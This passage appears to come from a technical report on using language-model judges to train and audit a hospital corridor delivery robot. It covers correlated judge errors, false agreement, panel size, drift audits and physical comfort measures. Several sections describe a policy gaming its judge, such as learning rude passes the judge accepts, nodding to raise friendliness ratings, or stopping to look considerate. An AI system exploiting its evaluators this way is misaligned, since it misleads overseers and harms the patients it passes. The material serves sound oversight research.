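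In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave machine translations of these conversations to five language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They told each model in the prompt that it was the robot and asked it to rate statements such as "The human appeared to enjoy talking with me". Each model rated every conversation five times. The table shows how each model's ratings correlated with the participants' ratings or, for overall quality, with those of three experts.

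| Item | Correlation with human ratings, lowest to highest of five models |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| Satisfaction | 0.18 to 0.65 |
| Interest | 0.34 to 0.67 |
| Comfort | −0.67 to −0.44 |
| Overall quality | −0.33 to −0.21 |

The correlations for overall quality could be due to chance, but those for comfort could not easily be.

Each model gave nearly the same ratings when it repeated the task. Two of them, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also agreed closely with each other on the Godspeed and RoSAS questionnaires, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.84 on seven of the eight scales. The correlation was 0.55 for perceived safety, which is one of the scales that matter most in a hospital corridor. Nobody had collected human answers to these questionnaires for the same conversations, so the agreement doesn't show that either model was right.

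Lockwood and colleagues also tried VADER, a much simpler program that scores text using a list of positive and negative words. Its scores correlated with people's enjoyment at 0.67, about as well as the better language models' scores did, and with their comfort at −0.27, too weak to rule out chance. VADER is unrelated to the language models, so the similar pattern probably reflects what the transcripts contain and how the researchers coded the answers.

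In a small pilot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran Nao, a small humanoid robot, and rated its conversations with four members of the laboratory after every turn and again at the end. The model also received camera images of three participants. The people and the model both gave enjoyment an average of 4.50 out of 5, but the people rated strangeness at 3.50 and the model rated it at 1.25.

Two participants account for most of that gap. They asked the robot about consciousness and souls, and at the end they rated the strangeness of the conversation at 5, while the model rated it at 1. Another participant eventually told the robot, "I don't want to talk to you." The model lowered its enjoyment rating for that turn from 4 to 2 and raised strangeness from 1 to 3. It could apparently detect discomfort that a participant stated, but not the strangeness that the first two felt while chatting happily.

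The pilot cannot show whether judging itself made the model lenient, because no other model rated the same four conversations. Another judge might have missed the strangeness too. The larger study offers a weak comparison, since one of its judges, GPT-3.5, was closely related to the model behind Furhat. GPT-3.5 overrated people's interest more than any other judge, giving it 4.36 when people's own ratings came to 3.20. But GPT-4o-mini overrated satisfaction and comfort slightly more than GPT-3.5 did, so there is no clear sign of favouritism.

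### Could the comfort result be a coding error?

The comfort score is the reversed answer to "It felt strange talking to the robot", so a strangeness rating of x becomes a comfort score of 6 − x. If only one of the two sets of answers was reversed, a correlation of 0.6 would appear as −0.6.

A different explanation, from Lockwood and colleagues, is that the models mistook engagement for comfort. People can be fascinated by a talking machine and still find it strange. This is plausible for the two philosophical conversations in the pilot, but it does not easily explain a strong negative correlation across 25 people. In the original data, with strangeness reverse-scored, the four items formed a consistent scale with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.57 between items if they vary about equally. People who enjoyed the conversation more therefore tended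 to find it less strange. A model that reused its enjoyment rating for comfort should have got a positive correlation.

When Irfan and colleagues had three human experts rate enjoyment from video, the experts' overall ratings correlated with self-reported comfort at 0.42.

A control experiment with artificial conversations is inconclusive. GPT-4o wrote happy, neutral, frustrated and hostile conversations, and the models ranked them correctly on four items. On the strangeness item the correlation was −1.0. The researchers treat this as a repeat of the failure, but it is the correct result if the item wasn't reverse-scored, because a happy conversation should seem less strange than a hostile one.

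The published averages don't help either, because people's average comfort was 3.00, and reversing a five-point scale leaves an average of 3 unchanged. The models' averages lay between 3.60 and 4.14, which makes sense as comfort but not as strangeness, given that two of the same models rated discomfort close to the minimum. Any mistake is therefore more likely to be in the human column. For example, someone may have reversed answers that were already reversed, which would also explain why seven participants seemed to combine high enjoyment with high strangeness.

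None of this proves an error, but the original ratings are public, and recalculating the correlations with both codings would probably show whether there is one. If the negative sign is real, training a robot to raise the judge's comfort score could make people more uneasy, whereas if it is a coding error, the judge is a moderately good guide to comfort. The gap in the pilot remains either way, because it comes from comparing strangeness ratings directly.

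### How similar different models' mistakes are

A judge and a policy from different companies may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had guessed at random among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for guessing.

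Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but accurate models also made similar mistakes when they shared neither. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. An engineer therefore can't assume that two models are different because they come from different companies.

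A judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark that model's wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each developer as a judge and found that these judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer. The judges understated the accuracy of stronger models because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

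A stronger model could still benefit from its similarity to the judge, so accuracy has to be taken into account. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, did this with a measure of similarity that removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. In the simplest version, which counts only whether each model is right or wrong, two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time agree on 82 per cent of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If two models with that accuracy agree on 91 per cent, κ is 0.5. The researchers' version also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer.

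Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51 per cent.

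Similarity also matters when one model trains on another's labels. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger language models on answers from smaller ones. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. A VLM policy may likewise gain little from training on a similar model's labels, though nobody has tested this on a robot.

Shared errors may be becoming more common. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. All these models are now old, but the trend gives no reason to expect newer judges to be more independent.

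### When two judges approve the same rude pass

Two judges can share errors to different degrees. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define false agreement as the case in which both models accept the same false claim. For the corridor, take only the rude passes and the claim that each one was polite. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of rude passes that the two judges accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

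FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose one judge accepts 10 per cent of rude passes and the other 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5 per cent of them. At a correlation of 0.3, the second term adds

0.3 × √(0.1 × 0.9) × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.0196,

which brings false agreement to about 2.5 per cent, five times as high. The better judge makes mistakes on 5 per cent of rude passes, so the other judge now exposes only about half of these by disagreeing. With independent errors, it would expose nine in ten. False agreement can never exceed 5 per cent here, because both judges have to make the mistake.

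These rates apply before training. If the policy learns against the first judge alone, its remaining rude passes will increasingly be ones that this judge accepts. In the example, the second judge accepts about 25 per cent (0.0246/0.10) of those passes, compared with 5 per cent of all rude passes, so its error rate would appear to rise fivefold even though the judge had not changed. A held-out second judge is still worth having, because it would catch three in four of the rude passes that the first accepts. If the engineer rewards only passes that both judges approve, training will favour the 2.5 per cent of rude passes that neither catches.

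Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families helps. They used 15 open models and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing across families lowered the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

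The benefit is so small because a change of family reduces only the second term of the formula, while a less accurate partner increases the first. In the corridor example, a correlation of 0.36 gives 2.9 per cent false agreement. If the engineer replaces the better judge with one from another family that accepts 10 per cent of rude passes, and the correlation falls to 0.26, false agreement rises to 3.3 per cent. An engineer should measure both error rates and the correlation on labelled clips before choosing a pair. If the policy contains a VLM, the engineer can ask it the same perception questions as the judge and use the formula to estimate how often both will misread a scene.

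### How many judges a panel is worth

Adding more judges runs into the same problem. If J judges have equally large errors and an average correlation of ρ between them, their average is only as reliable as that of

J_eff = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Five judges at a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5. However many more the engineer adds at that correlation, the panel will never count as more than 1/0.6, or 1.7.

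*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlated across nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each item, and their majority answer counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge.

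Even when the judges all agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's value to 1.9 independent votes, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Human annotators were more independent, with ten counting as between four and six independent votes. On difficult sentences, the majority answer may just be the more popular reading, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements.

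In the social navigation paper *AutoSpatial*, Kong, Song and colleagues (2025) had both models and people assess the same systems. They trained a small VLM to describe street scenes and say what a robot should do. One baseline was the same VLM trained only on 72 human-annotated scenes, and another had no extra training. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the answers from 1 to 10. Seven people, mostly graduate students, ranked the three systems on a sample of 49 scenes. The table shows the results for each system's explanation of its decision.

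| System | Average score from three judges (higher is better) | Average human rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSpatial | 6.60 | 1.55 |
| Trained on 72 annotated scenes | 5.94 | 1.73 |
| No extra training | 5.89 | 2.53 |

All three judges and the human raters put AutoSpatial first. But the judges scored the two baselines almost the same, while people clearly preferred the one trained on 72 annotated scenes and placed it close behind AutoSpatial. Ranks and scores are hard to compare, because a slight difference that everyone notices can change the ranks a lot. Even so, an engineer who relied on the judges' average score would have missed most of the improvement that people saw from that training.

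Optimisation makes a correlated panel less useful still. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when someone generates K candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the judges have no constant bias and extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

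√(2v ln K),

where v is the variance of the panel's average error, or the variance of one judge's error divided by J_eff. Suppose each judge's errors have a standard deviation of one point and the engineer chooses the best of 100 candidates. The limit is 3.0 points for one judge, 2.5 for five judges with a correlation of 0.6, and 1.4 for five independent judges. The correlated panel costs five times as much to query as a single judge but removes only about a sixth of the possible overstatement. The result does not automatically extend to training, because a policy that keeps adapting to the panel can change the distribution of its errors.

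Averaging still helped a little when Afrin and Shihab tried it on school mathematics problems. Five judges together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining their scores was clearly better than averaging.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a common error

An engineer might hope to find a common error by studying the scores closely enough, but there is a short proof that this is impossible without further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab write judge j's score for an episode as

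r_j = q + b_j + e_j,

where q is the true quality, b_j is the judge's constant leniency or severity, and e_j is its error on this episode. Now choose any quantity h that varies from episode to episode and averages zero. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = r_j.

The scores are the same as before, so no calculation from the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Adding judges doesn't help, since h cancels for each of them.

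Suppose three judges score a robot's intrusive pass 7, 8 and 8. If patients would also give it about 8, the judges are right, but if patients would give it 3, every judge overrates it by four or five points. We can't tell which is true from the judges' scores or from how closely they agree, because both are the same in either case.

Disagreement therefore measures only part of the risk. Let each error be the sum of a common part c and an individual part u, with all these parts independent of one another. The panel's average error then has variance

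Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

while the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their average, is

[(J − 1)/J] Var(u)

once the judges' constant differences have been removed. The common part does not appear in the second expression at all. An engineer who sends only disputed episodes to human reviewers will find the judges' individual mistakes and miss the ones they share.

### Making the checks less alike

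Changing the sensor can reduce shared errors more than changing the model. If two judges use the same forward camera, neither can detect the patient behind the robot, even if the models are unrelated. One of them could instead use a ceiling camera or distances from the robot's laser scanner. In the earlier example, this might reduce the correlation from 0.3 to 0.05, which would lower false agreement from 2.5 to 0.8 per cent if the new judge were equally accurate.

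The second input has to contain new evidence. Lockwood and colleagues gave some models emotion labels and pictures of faces along with the transcripts, and neither improved the comfort ratings. But GPT-4o-mini had inferred the labels from the conversation, and an image generator had drawn the faces to match the labels, so neither could reveal anything the participants had kept to themselves. Real signs of unease, such as stepping back or looking away, might have done so, but only if the judge could detect them. Kong and colleagues report that their models struggled with gaze and body language.

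Complementary questions can expose some shared errors without human labels. The engineer writes two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "the robot was closer to the patient at the end of the clip than at the start" and its negation. Each judge assesses them in separate queries. A judge that accepts both statements has made a mistake, and if two judges do so, both have accepted the same false statement. Gorbett and colleagues call the share of pairs on which this happens the consistency floor, because the rate of false agreement cannot be lower.

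In their example, two models assess 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in 10. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true statement, so the floor is 6 per cent. In the other 4, both reject the true statement, and their answers look like correct ones. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor accounted for 30 to 78 per cent of the false agreement in written answers, depending on the dataset.

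A high floor is therefore a good reason to reject a pair of judges, but a floor of zero is weak evidence in their favour. Models trained to give consistent answers to complementary statements had low floors and still shared many errors. The statements must also be true complements. "The robot gave way" and "the patient gave way" are not, because both may have stopped, or neither.

With open models, the engineer can also check the judges' confidence. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both models accepted by the confidence of the less confident probe. The ranking put a false claim above a true one for review 77 per cent of the time. Their detectors did worse on unfamiliar datasets, at about 65 per cent. This is accurate enough to choose which approved passes people should watch first, but the engineer still needs random samples to find the errors that both judges make with confidence.

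Only an outside measurement can determine the size of the shared error. This could be a rating from someone who met the robot and has not seen the judge's scores, or a distance calculated from recorded positions. Another VLM is a poor substitute. When Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judge models from different families, their scores correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where there was no answer to check. Judging a robot's courtesy in a corridor is much more like judging responses to the open-ended prompts.

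Outside measurements also contain errors, which can look like errors by the judges. If a tired patient rates a good pass two points too low, every judge appears to have overrated it by two points. Over many episodes, such noise adds the same amount to the apparent variance of each judge's error and to the covariance between any two judges' errors.

A second, independent measurement helps separate the judges' shared error from random measurement error. The engineer subtracts each measurement from the judges' average score, removes the constant offset from each set of differences, multiplies the two differences for each episode and averages the products. Random errors in the two measurements cancel out, while an error common to the judges remains. This works only if the measurements have unrelated errors, so one patient and a ceiling camera would be a better choice than two patients who shared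 the same bad view of the robot. The engineer would first have to convert the camera's distances to the patient's rating scale, and could use them to confirm only the part of courtesy that depends on distance.

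## Detecting drift with human ratings and physical measures

An outside measurement can detect drift only if the engineer repeats it the same way throughout training. Drift is a change in the judge-human gap, which is the average human rating minus the average judge rating on the same episodes. A gap of −0.5 means the judge rates the robot half a point higher than people do, on average. If the gap becomes more negative while the judge's scores rise, the policy is probably exploiting the judge.

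The evidence on human ratings comes from people who watched filmed or simulated robots, and the statistical methods come mostly from robot manipulation.

### Deciding whose experience counts

One delivery can affect a patient the robot passes, a nurse watching from a doorway and the person waiting for the linen. Francis and colleagues point out that a passer-by may care mainly about discomfort, while someone receiving an object may want to know more about the robot's movements. The engineer should report each group's ratings separately, because high ratings from recipients could hide low ratings from patients in a combined score.

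Ratings also depend on the rater's viewpoint. Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Point of View*, had 24 people watch identical robot movements in virtual reality from overhead, as the pedestrian nearest the robot and as the farthest one. The robot passed the nearest pedestrian at 0.95 metres and the farthest at 2.53 metres. Participants rated the robot's sociability (for example, warm and trustworthy) and disturbance (for example, scary and creepy) on seven-point scales. The table shows the average ratings for one trajectory from a trained policy, with and without the robot nodding its head towards the participant.

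| Viewpoint | Sociability | Sociability with nod | Disturbance | Disturbance with nod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead | 3.99 | 3.99 | 2.31 | 2.07 |
| Farthest pedestrian | 4.00 | 4.71 | 1.92 | 2.47 |
| Nearest pedestrian | 3.50 | 4.48 | 2.51 | 2.91 |

Across all the trajectories tested, the nearest pedestrian found the robot significantly more disturbing than the overhead viewer did. An audit based on overhead video would therefore miss some of the discomfort. The nod made the robot seem about a point more sociable to the nearest pedestrian but did not make it less disturbing. If an audit measured only friendliness, a policy could improve its rating by nodding at patients while passing just as close to them.

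Francis and colleagues consider ratings from people who were present the gold standard. Researchers can collect these by stopping people just after an ordinary encounter, which Agrawal and colleagues say others have done with a cleaning robot at a train station. Video ratings cost much less. For *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026), online participants each rated 20 overhead videos in about 15 minutes for $3, or 15 cents a rating. These ratings were second-hand, because participants had to guess how competent the robot seemed to the person following it.

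A reasonable compromise is to have video raters score every audited episode and to ask people who were present to rate a random sample of those episodes. The engineer can then measure how much the two kinds of rating differ.

### Setting the rules before training

The engineer should write the questions before the first audit and keep them unchanged. Francis and colleagues recommend answers that respond directly to the question, such as "unsafe" to "safe", with a "not applicable" option. They also warn that long questionnaires produce less reliable answers and that frequent ones discourage people from taking part. The validated questionnaires described in the background section may be too long to use after every pass. Three questions would do for the corridor:

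- How comfortable was the way the robot passed you, from 1 to 5?
- Did you have to change your path or speed because of it?
- Did it do anything it should not have done?

The judge should answer the first question on the same scale, or the gap will partly reflect a difference in wording.

At each checkpoint, the engineer freezes the policy, runs it on new episodes and draws an audit sample from them at random. The pool includes episodes in which the robot collided or ran out of time to make a delivery. Nobody may replace a dull episode with a more interesting one, and the judge's scores must not influence the draw.

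Raters should not see those scores or know which checkpoint they are watching. With video, the engineer can shuffle clips from several checkpoints into one batch and add some old clips that earlier raters have already scored. If the new raters score these old clips half a point higher, they are more lenient than the earlier raters, and without the old clips this could have looked like an improvement in the robot. In a real corridor, the operator who supervises the robot should not know the checkpoint either.

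Not every episode needs a large panel, even though raters will disagree. Suppose differences between episodes and differences between raters contribute equally to a total variance of 1. One rating for each of 100 episodes gives an average with a standard error of 0.10. Five ratings for each of 20 episodes cost the same but give a standard error of 0.17. For yes-or-no questions about harm, two or three raters per episode are worth the money, since one inattentive person can miss a shove.

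Finally, the engineer writes down the stopping rule, because after two weeks of training a team without a written rule will find reasons to carry on. For example, training stops if the gap has fallen by more than 0.3 points since the first audit and the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, or if the share of people forced to change course has risen by more than an agreed amount. The rule should also include the checkpoint to return to.

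### Correcting the judge's average

A judge can score thousands of episodes in the time it takes people to rate a hundred. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a small set of reliable labels with many model predictions and still get valid confidence intervals. For an average rating, the estimate is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [yⱼ − f(xⱼ)],

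where f is the judge's score, y is the human rating, N is the number of episodes that only the judge scored and n is the size of the audit sample. The first term is the judge's average. The second is the judge-human gap, so the correction simply adds the gap to the judge's average.

The method makes no assumptions about how the judge works. But according to *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), the model must be independent of the labelled data, and both sets of cases must come from the same distribution. The engineer therefore can't retrain the judge on the audit ratings and then use the same ratings to correct it, or use last week's gap to correct the score of this week's policy.

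In an invented example, the judge's average for the delivery robot rises during training while the gap widens.

| | First checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average | 3.6 | 4.2 | +0.6 |
| Judge-human gap | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Corrected average | 3.5 | 3.4 | −0.1 |

Suppose people rated 100 episodes at each checkpoint, and the difference between human and judge ratings has a standard deviation of 1. The mean gap at each checkpoint then has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1, and the change in the gap between two checkpoints has a standard error of √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14. A change of 0.7 is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

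It is less certain that people now like the robot less. If the judge scored enough episodes to make its own average nearly exact, the 95 per cent interval for the change in the corrected average runs from about −0.4 to +0.2. People may have noticed a slight improvement, but it would be at most about a third as large as the one the judge reported.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, with a simulator in place of the judge and real trials in place of human ratings. They ran many simulated trials and repeated a random selection of them on real robots. This reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by 20 to 25 per cent. In one of their examples, the simulator differed so much from reality that using it did not reduce the number at all.

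A poor judge can even make the estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) notes that inaccurate predictions can produce wider intervals than the human labels would alone, and adds a weight λ to prevent this. For an average, the estimate becomes

μ̂ = ȳ + λ(f̄_all − f̄_audit),

where ȳ is the average human rating and the two f̄ terms are the judge's averages over the large set and the audit sample. When λ is 0, the estimate ignores the judge, and when λ is 1, it is the original formula. With the best λ and a very large number of judge scores, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the human average alone, where ρ is the correlation between judge and human ratings. At a correlation of 0.6, 100 audited episodes are worth 156 without the judge, but at 0.3 they are worth only 110. Reward hacking can lower this correlation, so the engineer should recalculate λ at every checkpoint.

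### Rare harms and repeated tests

An average rating can hide a serious problem in a minority of episodes. Suppose the share of passes in which the robot forces someone aside rises from 10 to 20 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the engineer needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

episodes at each checkpoint. With p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.2, this gives 196, or about 200. With only 100 episodes per checkpoint, the chance of detecting the rise is about one in two.

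Detecting rarer harms requires much larger samples. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent takes about 2,300 episodes per checkpoint. Even if raters find no harm in 200 episodes, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent. Staged tests and physical measures are more practical for harms this rare.

These figures assume that the episodes are independent. If 20 patients each rate ten passes, and ratings from the same patient correlate at 0.2, the 200 ratings are equivalent to only 200/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 71, independent ratings. It is better to have more people rate fewer passes each.

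Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If the engineer compares ten checkpoints with the initial policy, each at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 per cent among the ten tests, so that each uses the 0.5 per cent level. Detecting the rise from 10 to 20 per cent then takes about 330 episodes per checkpoint instead of about 200. The stricter test would still easily detect the five-standard-error drift in the example.

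The same problem arises when someone gets an inconclusive result, adds 50 episodes and tests again. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for comparing two robot policies that accounts for this repeated testing. The evaluator sets the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance, then uses the test after each pair of trials to decide whether to stop or continue. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, the evaluator declares no winner. The test needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than earlier methods of this kind. It works on yes-or-no outcomes, so it would suit comparing policies on whether anyone had to step aside.

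*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to ranking several policies on any bounded score, which could include a rating from 1 to 5. The evaluator can check the results at any time without inflating the error rate. Once the method settles one comparison, it passes that comparison's share of the permitted error to the others. The method needed up to 50 per cent fewer robot trials than other rigorous methods.

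The evaluator can also start with a guess about which policies will be easiest to tell apart. An engineer choosing among saved checkpoints after a training run could base this guess on the judge's scores. A wrong guess, such as one based on a judge that the policy had exploited, would make the audit take more trials, but the error guarantee for the ranking would still hold.

### Using people's ratings as the reward

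If people's ratings are more reliable, an engineer might want to train on them directly. Lee, Salim and colleagues did this with the humanoid robot Pepper in *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026). GPT-4.1 wrote code for gestures to accompany 50 fixed phrases, such as greetings and apologies. In each of five rounds, 50 new people watched 20 videos each and rated the gestures from 1 to 5 for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity, so each gesture received 20 sets of ratings. After each of the first four rounds, the team fine-tuned the model on people's preferences and added their ratings and a summary of their comments to its prompt.

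Gestures in the final round scored higher than those in the first for all three qualities and all five types of phrase. For example, the relevance rating of gestures for encouraging phrases rose from 2.00 to 2.78. The largest gain in expressiveness was only 0.32. Ratings rose sharply in the second round, fell somewhat and then recovered. By the end, only about half of the ratings were above 3.

This modest improvement took 5,000 sets of ratings from 250 people. At 15 cents a set, the ratings would cost about $750, plus the work of filming 50 gestures in every round. Time is the bigger obstacle. The model was updated only four times in this study, but each training run in the drawer experiments used about as many scored episodes as the whole study, and a robot learning that way can't wait for a new online survey before each update.

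The model also learned to get good ratings with a narrow range of gestures. After people criticised the arm movements, the next version mostly stopped moving the arms, and the one after that favoured head nods. By the fifth round, the gestures were less varied. Without the earlier feedback in its prompt, the fine-tuned model used the same four or five gestures for every type of phrase. Because people rated one clip at a time, a nod could score reasonably well every time, even though someone who talked to Pepper all afternoon might find the repetition tiresome.

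A corridor robot trained on ratings of short clips could similarly learn to stop whenever anyone approached. It would look considerate in each clip, but over a day it would deliver linen late and repeatedly block the corridor. Rewards based on human ratings therefore also need an audit, with new raters and questions about the robot's behaviour over a whole shift.

### Asking people only about uncertain cases

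Another way to save money is to ask people only about cases where the models disagree. *Preference VLM* describes a method, PrefVLM, in which an image-text similarity model first labels which of two segments of robot behaviour is better, and a reward network learns from these labels. PrefVLM then compares each label with the network's prediction. It measures the difference as −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the labelled choice.

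PrefVLM accepts labels without checking them if the difference is small. If the difference exceeds 6.9 (p below 0.001), it reverses the label automatically. It sends people a random sample of the pairs in between, as many as the budget allows. Their answers also help adapt the similarity model to the task.

PrefVLM matched a standard preference method on five simulated manipulation tasks with 1,000 human labels instead of 2,000. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes PrefVLM's successor, ROVED, which needed 50 to 80 per cent fewer labels than earlier methods. ROVED can also send uncertain pairs to a larger VLM instead of a person, but the larger model may share the first one's errors.

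Having people review only the doubtful pairs is a sensible way to collect training labels but a poor way to audit a judge. Suppose the judge consistently picks passes in which the robot pushes past a patient. The reward network learns from the judge's labels and soon predicts the same choice with a probability of 0.95. Because the prediction differs from the label by only 0.05, PrefVLM accepts the label without human review, and the mistake enters the reward. The rule for reversing labels could even turn a correct label into a wrong one if the network gives the wrong choice a high probability.

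PrefVLM's tests show that the filter needs human labels. When the team used the filter without any, it amplified the judge's errors. In another test, they removed the part of training that teaches the similarity model how actions change the scene. Success rose at first, then declined as the policy moved away from the behaviour that people had labelled.

An engineer can use one set of labels for both purposes by giving every episode a known chance of selection. Suppose the judge is uncertain about 100 episodes and confident about 900. People could review half of the uncertain ones and 5 per cent of the confident ones, or 95 in total. To estimate the average gap, each reviewed uncertain episode counts twice and each reviewed confident one counts 20 times. This weighting avoids undercounting the judge's confident mistakes, although the estimate is less precise than one from a simple random sample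 of the same size.

### Physical checks

Physical measures need no raters, so the engineer can calculate them for every episode. In *EvoNav*, the robot's success rate rose, but so did its intrusion time ratio, which meant it was spending more time in people's way. Francis and colleagues recommend several of the measures below. A badly behaved robot can do well on any one of them, so the engineer should read them together.

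| Measure | What it detects | How a bad policy could still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | Close passes | People press themselves against the wall |
| Share of time within a set distance | Crowding and following | The robot stays just outside the limit |
| Intrusion time ratio | Blocking people's future positions | People change course early to avoid the robot |
| Minimum time to collision | Fast, direct approaches | The robot creeps up slowly from behind |
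| Time spent stalled | Freezing in doorways | The robot keeps moving by pushing through |
| People's walking time and sideways movement | People slowing down or stepping aside | People stop using the corridor |

The engineer can use a ceiling camera to measure how far people step aside for the robot, comparing those who meet it with those who walk the same stretch while it is elsewhere. Suppose patients normally move 0.2 metres sideways, but move 0.5 metres when they meet the initial policy and 0.9 metres when they meet the trained one. Some of this movement is ordinary courtesy, as when two people pass each other, but the increase during training suggests that the robot has learned to rely more on patients to move out of its way.

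Kou, Gu and colleagues, in *RLSLM*, used a more detailed physical measure of comfort. It comes from earlier behavioural experiments, which produced a map of discomfort around each person. The discomfort between the robot and a person at distance d is

F = I_robot × I_person / d²,

where each I is

I = m max(cos θ, 0) + n + 1.43 B.

Here θ is the angle between the direction that party is facing and the line to the other, and B depends on the outline of the body. The values of m and n come from the experiments and are 0.438 and 0.630 for a person. With these values, discomfort directly in front of someone is about 42 per cent higher than at the same distance behind. Passing 1.2 metres in front of a patient therefore gives the same discomfort value as passing 1.0 metre behind, if the robot's orientation towards the patient is the same in both cases.

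The reward combines progress towards the goal, a penalty for each step, and this discomfort, capped and added up over everyone present. As printed, the formula adds the discomfort instead of subtracting it, which would reward crowding. The program presumably subtracts it, since a larger weight on discomfort made the virtual robot take wider detours.

Thirty students and university staff then took the place of a bystander in virtual reality and rated how comfortable they felt as the robot passed. The trained policy averaged 4.21 out of 5, 1.12 points higher than the better of two rule-based methods. People can therefore prefer a policy trained on a readable social reward to rule-based methods, or at least to these two. All the bystanders stood still, though, so the experiment did not test whether the robot would make walking patients step aside.

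For an audit, the engineer could calculate the same discomfort score from recorded positions and the directions people face. The formula has no term for speed, so a robot that passes quickly gets the same value at each point as one that passes slowly. Like any held-out measure, the score must stay out of the training reward.

### Monitoring after deployment

Once the robot is in service, the gap can change even if the policy does not. The supplier may update the judge, different people may use the corridor, or the same people may get used to the robot. Auditors have to separate these causes before anyone retrains the policy.

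After each update to the judge, as after retraining, the engineer uses the new version to score a frozen set of human-rated clips. Suppose the gap between human ratings and judge scores (human minus judge) moves from −0.2 to −0.6 after an update, and the new version scores the frozen clips 0.3 points higher than the old one did. The update probably explains about 0.3 of the 0.4-point change. If the old version is still available, the engineer can check this by scoring recent episodes with both versions, since those episodes may contain behaviour that the frozen clips lack. The frozen clips must also stay out of the judge's training data. New examples can go in a second set, so that scores on the first remain comparable from year to year.

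Changes in who rates the robot are harder to separate from changes in the robot itself. Patients come and go, while nurses meet the robot every day. Suppose newcomers rate it 3.0 on average and regulars 4.0. If newcomers fall from 60 to 20 per cent of the raters, the average rises from 3.4 to 3.8 even though neither group has changed its opinion. The engineer should therefore record roughly how often each rater has met the robot and report first meetings separately.

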